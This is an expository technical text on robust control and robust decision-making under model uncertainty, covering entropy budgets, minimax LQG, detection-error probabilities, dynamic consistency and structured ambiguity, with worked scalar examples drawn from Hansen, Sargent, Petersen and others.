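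The number $1/\gamma$ is a lower bound on the model error the loop can tolerate, and the actual limit can be much larger. The small-gain argument guarantees stability for every error block driven by the output $z=(x,u)$ with gain below $1/\gamma$, which is 0.71 at $\theta=0.5$. An error $k$ in the coefficient gives $h=kx$. Since $x$ is part of $z$, this block has gain at most $|k|$, so the guarantee covers errors smaller than 0.71 in either direction. The actual loop tolerates any decrease and an increase of up to 3.45, almost five times the guaranteed limit.

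For a weak actuator, by contrast, the same figure is nearly exact, as the loop remains stable until the actuator has lost 78 per cent of its strength. The bound is loose for the coefficient because $u$ is 4.45 times as large as $x$, which makes $z$ much larger than $x$. A designer who knows the controller can use this ratio to calculate the block's gain, which is only $|k|/4.56$. Repeating the test with this value and the loop's actual gain of 1.32 gives the exact limit of 3.45.

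Setting $1/\gamma$ equal to the expected parameter error can therefore be far too cautious. In this example, an error of 1 would require $\gamma=1$, which no controller achieves, although even the standard regulator remains stable under that error.

### A budget instead of a price

A designer may find it easier to say how large the model error could be than to put a price on it. Hansen and colleagues show how to convert one into the other. Let $\lambda=\gamma^2$ be the price of relative entropy and $W(\lambda)$ the value of the penalty game. Let $C(\eta)$ be the lowest worst-case expected cost when the opponent pays nothing but must keep its relative entropy, discounted over time, at or below a budget $\eta$. Stated for costs, their result is

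$$C(\eta)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\{W(\lambda)+\lambda\eta\}, \qquad W(\lambda)=\max_{\eta\ge0}\{C(\eta)-\lambda\eta\}.$$

This is a *Legendre transform* pair. The parameter $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier for the budget. Where $C$ is differentiable, $\lambda$ is the rate at which the worst-case cost rises as the budget grows.

Deriving the first formula takes two steps. For a fixed controller, the expected cost is linear in the opponent's model and relative entropy is convex, so the Lagrange multiplier theorem replaces the bound on relative entropy with a penalty on it, weighted by a multiplier. The best multiplier depends on the controller, but the designer minimises over controllers and the formula minimises over multipliers, and the two minimisations can be done in either order. One can therefore solve the penalty game for each multiplier and choose the multiplier afterwards.

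If the constrained problem has a solution for a given budget, some penalty gives the same controller. To find a budget for a given penalty, Hansen and colleagues also assume that the minimum and maximum can be swapped, which Isaacs' condition ensures. The match need not be unique in either direction.

In a game without noise, the disturbance energy $\tfrac12\int|h|^2dt$ takes the place of relative entropy. In the scalar example with $\theta=0.5$, so $\lambda=2$, the value from $x=1$ is 2.22 and the worst disturbance has energy 1.01. A designer who starts with an energy budget of 1.01 therefore recovers $\theta=0.5$, with a worst-case cost of $2.22+2\times1.01\approx4.25$. The matching budget rises much faster than $\theta$, from 0.11 at $\theta=0.25$ to 81 at $\theta=0.9$.

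Petersen gives an example with a single random variable $w$. Under the nominal model it is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the cost is $\tfrac12w^2$, and the entropy budget is $\tfrac12$. Each price $\lambda>1$ gives an upper bound on the expected cost,

$$\tfrac\lambda2\left[1-\log\left(1-\tfrac1\lambda\right)\right].$$

For a given budget, the bound is looser when $\lambda$ is too close to breakdown or too high. It is 2.84 at $\lambda=1.01$, just above breakdown, and 5.53 at $\lambda=10$, compared with a minimum of 1.57 at $\lambda\approx1.47$.

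In this example, an entropy budget also overstates the worst cost when it admits errors that cannot occur. If only the mean of $w$ could be wrong, the budget would allow a shift of 1 and the worst cost would be 1. But the budget lets the opponent triple the variance instead, which raises the cost to 1.57.

### A budget that grows with the state

A fixed budget does not suit a wrong coefficient, because the resulting disturbance depends on how far the state strays. In 2000 Ian Petersen, Matthew James and Paul Dupuis introduced a budget that depends on the behaviour of the system. Their *minimax LQG* method, which Petersen's overview presents for discrete time, allows every model $\nu$ that satisfies

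$$R(\nu\|\mu)\le E^\nu\Big[d+\tfrac12\sum_t|\zeta_t|^2\Big],\qquad \zeta_t=E_1x_t+E_2u_t.$$

Here $\zeta$ is the signal that drives the model error, and the constant $d$ allows for errors that do not depend on it. The constraint admits every linear or nonlinear error block whose output has no more energy than $\zeta$.

Now attach a multiplier $\tau$ to the constraint. With $L$ for the total cost, the opponent maximises

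$$E^\nu\Big[L+\tfrac\tau2\sum_t|\zeta_t|^2\Big]-\tau R(\nu\|\mu)+\tau d.$$

This is the risk-sensitive problem with $\theta=1/\tau$ and an added quadratic penalty on $\zeta$, the signal that the model error can amplify. Since the new term is quadratic, the Riccati equations for control and filtering still apply, with $\tau E_1^\top E_1$ added to $Q$ and $\tau E_2^\top E_2$ to $R$, plus cross terms if $\zeta$ mixes state and control.

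The designer searches for the best multiplier as in guaranteed-cost control, where the multiplier $\tau$ is the reciprocal of the one used here. The search is one-dimensional regardless of how many states the system has. With noisy measurements, each trial value requires solving both Riccati equations and checking the coupling condition.

In the scalar example without noise, suppose the designer knows only that $|h|\le|x|$, so $\zeta=x$ and $d=0$. From $x=1$, the guaranteed cost is 2.58 at $\tau=2$ and 2.27 at $\tau=8$, and it is lowest at $\tau=4.24$, where it is 2.12. The resulting control, $u=-4.24x$, is the standard regulator for $a=2$. It is close to the earlier robust controller even though $\theta$ is now only 0.24, because most of the caution comes from the extra weight on the state.

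Petersen's example has two states, both unstable, and a horizon of 500 steps. The actuator may deliver between 0.5 and 1.5 times the commanded input, and the search gives $\tau=1.17$. The standard LQG controller performs slightly better when the actuator is accurate, but the minimax controller performs much better over the whole range. The comparison includes only constant actuator errors, while the constraint also allows sensor errors and errors that change over time, so it tests a small part of what the controller guards against.

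### Could the data tell the models apart?

Engineers can often read a tolerance off a data sheet, but economists cannot, so many of them choose $\theta$ by asking which model errors past data would have failed to reveal. Suppose that the nominal model and the worst-case model are equally likely to have generated a record of length $T$, and that a statistician picks the one with the higher likelihood. The *detection-error probability* is the chance of picking the wrong one. It is 50 per cent for identical models and approaches zero as the models become easier to distinguish. The designer lowers $\theta$ until this probability reaches a chosen threshold, commonly 10 or 20 per cent.

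For a constant drift shift $h$ the probability has an exact formula. The log-likelihood ratio is Gaussian with mean $\pm\tfrac12h^2T$ and variance $h^2T$, so the probability is $\Phi(-\tfrac12|h|\sqrt T)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. In the earlier example, the investor's asset has a volatility of 20 per cent and an estimated return of 4 per cent above the interest rate. With $\theta=1$ the worst-case return is 2 per cent above the interest rate, which corresponds to $h=-0.1$. After a hundred years of data the statistician would still choose the wrong model 31 per cent of the time, so this much caution does not seem excessive.

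Sometimes the data give no upper limit on $\theta$. The investor's worst-case excess return stays above zero however large $\theta$ is, and fifty years of data are not enough to distinguish even zero from 4 per cent with an error probability below 24 per cent. A threshold of 20 per cent would therefore permit any $\theta$, including values at which the investor holds almost none of the asset.

In a feedback loop the shift varies with the state, and an exact formula is rarely available. *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous* (Hansen and Sargent, 2019) uses a bound due to Herman Chernoff. Let $M$ be the likelihood ratio of the worst-case model to the nominal one. If the nominal model is true, the statistician errs when $M\ge1$. For any $q$ between 0 and 1, the indicator of this event is at most $M^q$, so the probability of the error is at most $E^\mu M^q$. The same argument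 applied to $1/M$ with exponent $1-q$ gives the same bound for the opposite error, and the average of the two errors is at most half this bound. For a long record of length $T$, the bound falls like $e^{-\rho T}$, and the best $q$ maximizes $\rho$.

In the scalar loop with unit noise, let the state return to zero at rate $\alpha$ under the nominal model and $\beta$ under the worst-case model. For a given $q$ the rate is

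$$\tfrac12\left[\sqrt{(1-q)\alpha^2+q\beta^2}-(1-q)\alpha-q\beta\right],$$

and its maximum over $q$ is

$$\rho=\frac{(\alpha-\beta)^2}{8(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

At $\theta=0.5$ we have $\alpha=3.45$, $\beta=1.22$ and $\rho=0.13$. For records that start at $x=0$, the bounds on the detection-error probability are:

| $\theta$ | Coefficient $a$ in the worst-case model | Bound for $T=10$ | Bound for $T=100$ |
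|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.26 | 49% | 37% |
| 0.25 | 1.77 | 40% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 3.22 | 14% | under 0.001% |
| 0.75 | 7.35 | 0.15% | practically zero |

With ten units of data, $\theta=0.5$ gives a bound of 14 per cent, so it is about as large as a threshold of 10 to 20 per cent allows. With a hundred units, the same bound requires $\theta\approx0.2$. The true probabilities are lower than the bounds. For the investor with a century of data, the Chernoff bound is 44 per cent and the exact probability is 31 per cent.

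The second column allows a simpler check. Hansen and Sargent follow the statistician Irving Good, who argued in 1952 that a minimax solution is reasonable only if its worst case is reasonable. An engineer who is sure that $a$ does not exceed 2 should find $\theta=0.5$ hard to justify, because its worst case is 3.22. At $\theta=0.3$ the worst case is about 2. This check is often more useful to an engineer than the detection test, which relies on old records and so cannot account for future wear.

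Economists also try to infer $\theta$ from how people behave. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* works through a 1999 model that Hansen, Sargent and Thomas Tallarini fitted to US data for 1970 to 1996. In this model, a consumer who distrusts the income forecast can spend exactly like a more patient one who trusts it, so economists cannot infer $\theta$ from consumption and investment. They can infer it from asset prices, because an investor who fears that the model is wrong demands extra return for holding risky assets.

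### Starting again halfway

When model error is limited by a budget for a whole run, the designer has to track how much of the budget is left at later times, which is unnecessary with a fixed penalty. A plan is *dynamically consistent* if a designer who reconsiders it halfway still wants to follow it. The penalty game with a constant $\theta$ has this property because dynamic programming solves it.

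In the scalar example, an energy budget of 1.01 gives the control $u=-4.45x$ from $x=1$. When the state has fallen to 0.5 under the worst disturbance, the opponent has used three quarters of the budget, and the best gain against the remaining quarter is still 4.45. If the designer instead resets the budget to 1.01 at that point, the best gain rises to about 6.5, and the original plan is no longer optimal.

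The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider objected to entropy budgets on grounds of dynamic consistency. They showed that a worst-case decision maker is dynamically consistent if the set of models is *rectangular*. A rectangular set allows certain predictions for the next step at each moment and history, and it contains every model that can be built by combining them. The set of models an entropy budget allows is not rectangular, because more distortion now leaves less for later. Epstein and Schneider recommend adding models until the set becomes rectangular.

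Hansen and colleagues answer that the designer can instead keep track of the remaining budget, which they call *continuation entropy*. It becomes an extra state variable $r$, with

$$dr=\left(\delta r-\tfrac12|h|^2-g^\top h\right)dt+g^\top dw,$$

where $\delta$ is the discount rate. The opponent chooses the distortion $h$ and also $g$, which divides the remaining budget among the possible outcomes of the noise. This game is recursive and leads to the same decisions as the penalty game with a constant $\theta$. Along its solution $r$ is a function of $x$, so in practice one solves the penalty game and never computes $r$.

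They also argue that making an entropy budget rectangular would remove the limit it places on changes in drift. In continuous time, a drift shift of size 10 that lasts for 0.001 units of time uses only $\tfrac12\times100\times0.001=0.05$ units of relative entropy. A rectangular set that allows this shift in each short interval also allows it in all of them together, so it contains a permanent shift of 10. Hansen and Sargent prove that the enlarged set contains every model that changes only the drift, however large its relative entropy.

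Their two-period example shows the same effect without short time intervals. With a budget of 0.05, the enlarged set places no restriction on what happens after any event whose nominal probability is below $1-e^{-0.05}$, or 4.9 per cent. The opponent can stay within the budget by choosing a model in which the event almost never happens, because predictions about what follows it then add almost nothing to the relative entropy. The enlarged set combines these predictions, however extreme, with models in which the event is likely.

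A rectangular set can still reproduce the robust decisions if it limits $\tfrac12|h|^2$ at each moment to its value in the worst-case solution. But the designer must then commit to limits computed in advance. Hansen and colleagues observe that Epstein and Schneider do not explain why a decision maker would commit to one rectangular set over another, just as Bayesian theory does not explain the choice of a prior.

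The reply shows that using a fixed penalty is a consistent way to act, but not that the remaining budget is a sensible measure of doubt at a later date. That budget reflects what an imagined opponent has used, not what the designer has learned. When the doubt concerns a component tolerance, a rectangular bound such as $|h|\le|Ex|$ describes it better than any total budget, because the same tolerance applies at every moment.

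### Known alternatives and unknown errors

A single $\theta$ has to cover two kinds of doubt. The designer may not know which of several specific models is best, and may also suspect that all of them are wrong. Hansen and Sargent (2022) call the first *structured ambiguity* and the second *misspecification*. In their formulation, the opponent may choose any shift $s$ from a set $S(x)$ of structured alternatives without penalty. It may then move to a shift $h$ outside the set, with a penalty of $\tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}|h-s|^2$.

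Completing the square gives $h=s+\theta\sigma^\top V_x$, and for costs the equation becomes

$$-V_t=\min_u\max_{s\in S(x)}\left\{\ell+V_x^\top(f+\sigma s)+\tfrac\theta2|\sigma^\top V_x|^2\right\},$$

with the usual second-derivative term if there is noise. The set $S(x)$ applies separately at each moment, so it is rectangular, and the penalty covers the remaining errors without enlarging it. The decisions are therefore dynamically consistent.

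In the scalar example, suppose the structured models are those with $a$ between 1 and 2. The worst case is always $a=2$, so the designer solves the robust Riccati equation with that value. The resulting controller is $u=-4.24x$ if the designer allows for no other model error, and $u=-5.57x$ with $\theta=0.25$. The second controller's cost is 6 per cent higher at $a=2$ but 19 per cent lower at $a=3$, which is outside the structured set. Because the structured set already covers the known range of $a$, the designer can choose $\theta$ for errors outside the set alone.

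The worst-case structured model need not have constant coefficients. The investors in Hansen and Sargent's 2019 paper are unsure how long changes in economic growth last. They fear that low growth will persist and that high growth will soon end. No constant persistence parameter describes both fears, so in the worst-case model persistence changes with the state of the economy. A designer who believes the unknown parameter is constant should check whether such a model is plausible.

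Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023), draw a related distinction between changing a decision maker's prior (the probability assigned to each parameter value) and changing what each parameter value predicts. A separate penalty can limit each kind of change. For a linear regulator with unknown matrices, changing the prior only reweights the candidate matrices, while changing the predictions also allows dynamics that none of the candidates can produce.

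### Carrying theta from one problem to another

Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, warn against mechanically reusing a value of $\theta$ that was reasonable in an earlier problem. Economists routinely carry a coefficient of risk aversion from one setting to another, but parameters that represent doubt about a prior do not carry over in the same way.

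Their argument concerns the length of a time step. Suppose a cost rises over a step of length $\varepsilon$ by $m\varepsilon$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $s^2\varepsilon$, where the drift $m$ is unknown and has prior variance $v$. The exponential criterion adds $\tfrac\theta2s^2\varepsilon$ for the noise and $\tfrac\theta2v\varepsilon^2$ for the unknown drift, whose contribution to the cost has variance $v\varepsilon^2$. Over one unit of time, ignoring learning, these adjustments total $\tfrac\theta2s^2$ for the noise, whatever the step length, but only $\tfrac\theta2v\varepsilon$ for the drift. A designer who samples a hundred times as often and keeps the same $\theta$ for both would lose 99 per cent of the protection against a wrong prior.

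The reason is that a different prior changes the cost of a short step only slightly, while its relative entropy does not shrink with the step. Hansen and Miao therefore penalize changes to the prior in proportion to the step length $\varepsilon$, which amounts to using $\theta/\varepsilon$. They at first describe the adjustment as ad hoc, then justify it on the grounds that its effect survives in continuous time.

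The same $\theta$ can represent very different amounts of model error in two systems, even if they share the same equation and cost weights. At $\theta=0.5$ the worst-case model raises the coefficient by 2.22 when $a=1$, but by only 0.22 when $a=-1$. After ten units of data, the bound on the detection-error probability is 14 per cent in the unstable system ($a=1$) and 49 per cent in the stable one ($a=-1$). Lowering the stable system's bound to 14 per cent would require $\theta\approx1.9$, close to the breakdown at 2. The worst-case model would then have a coefficient of about 0.5 and be unstable without control, which an engineer who knows the system is stable can rule out.
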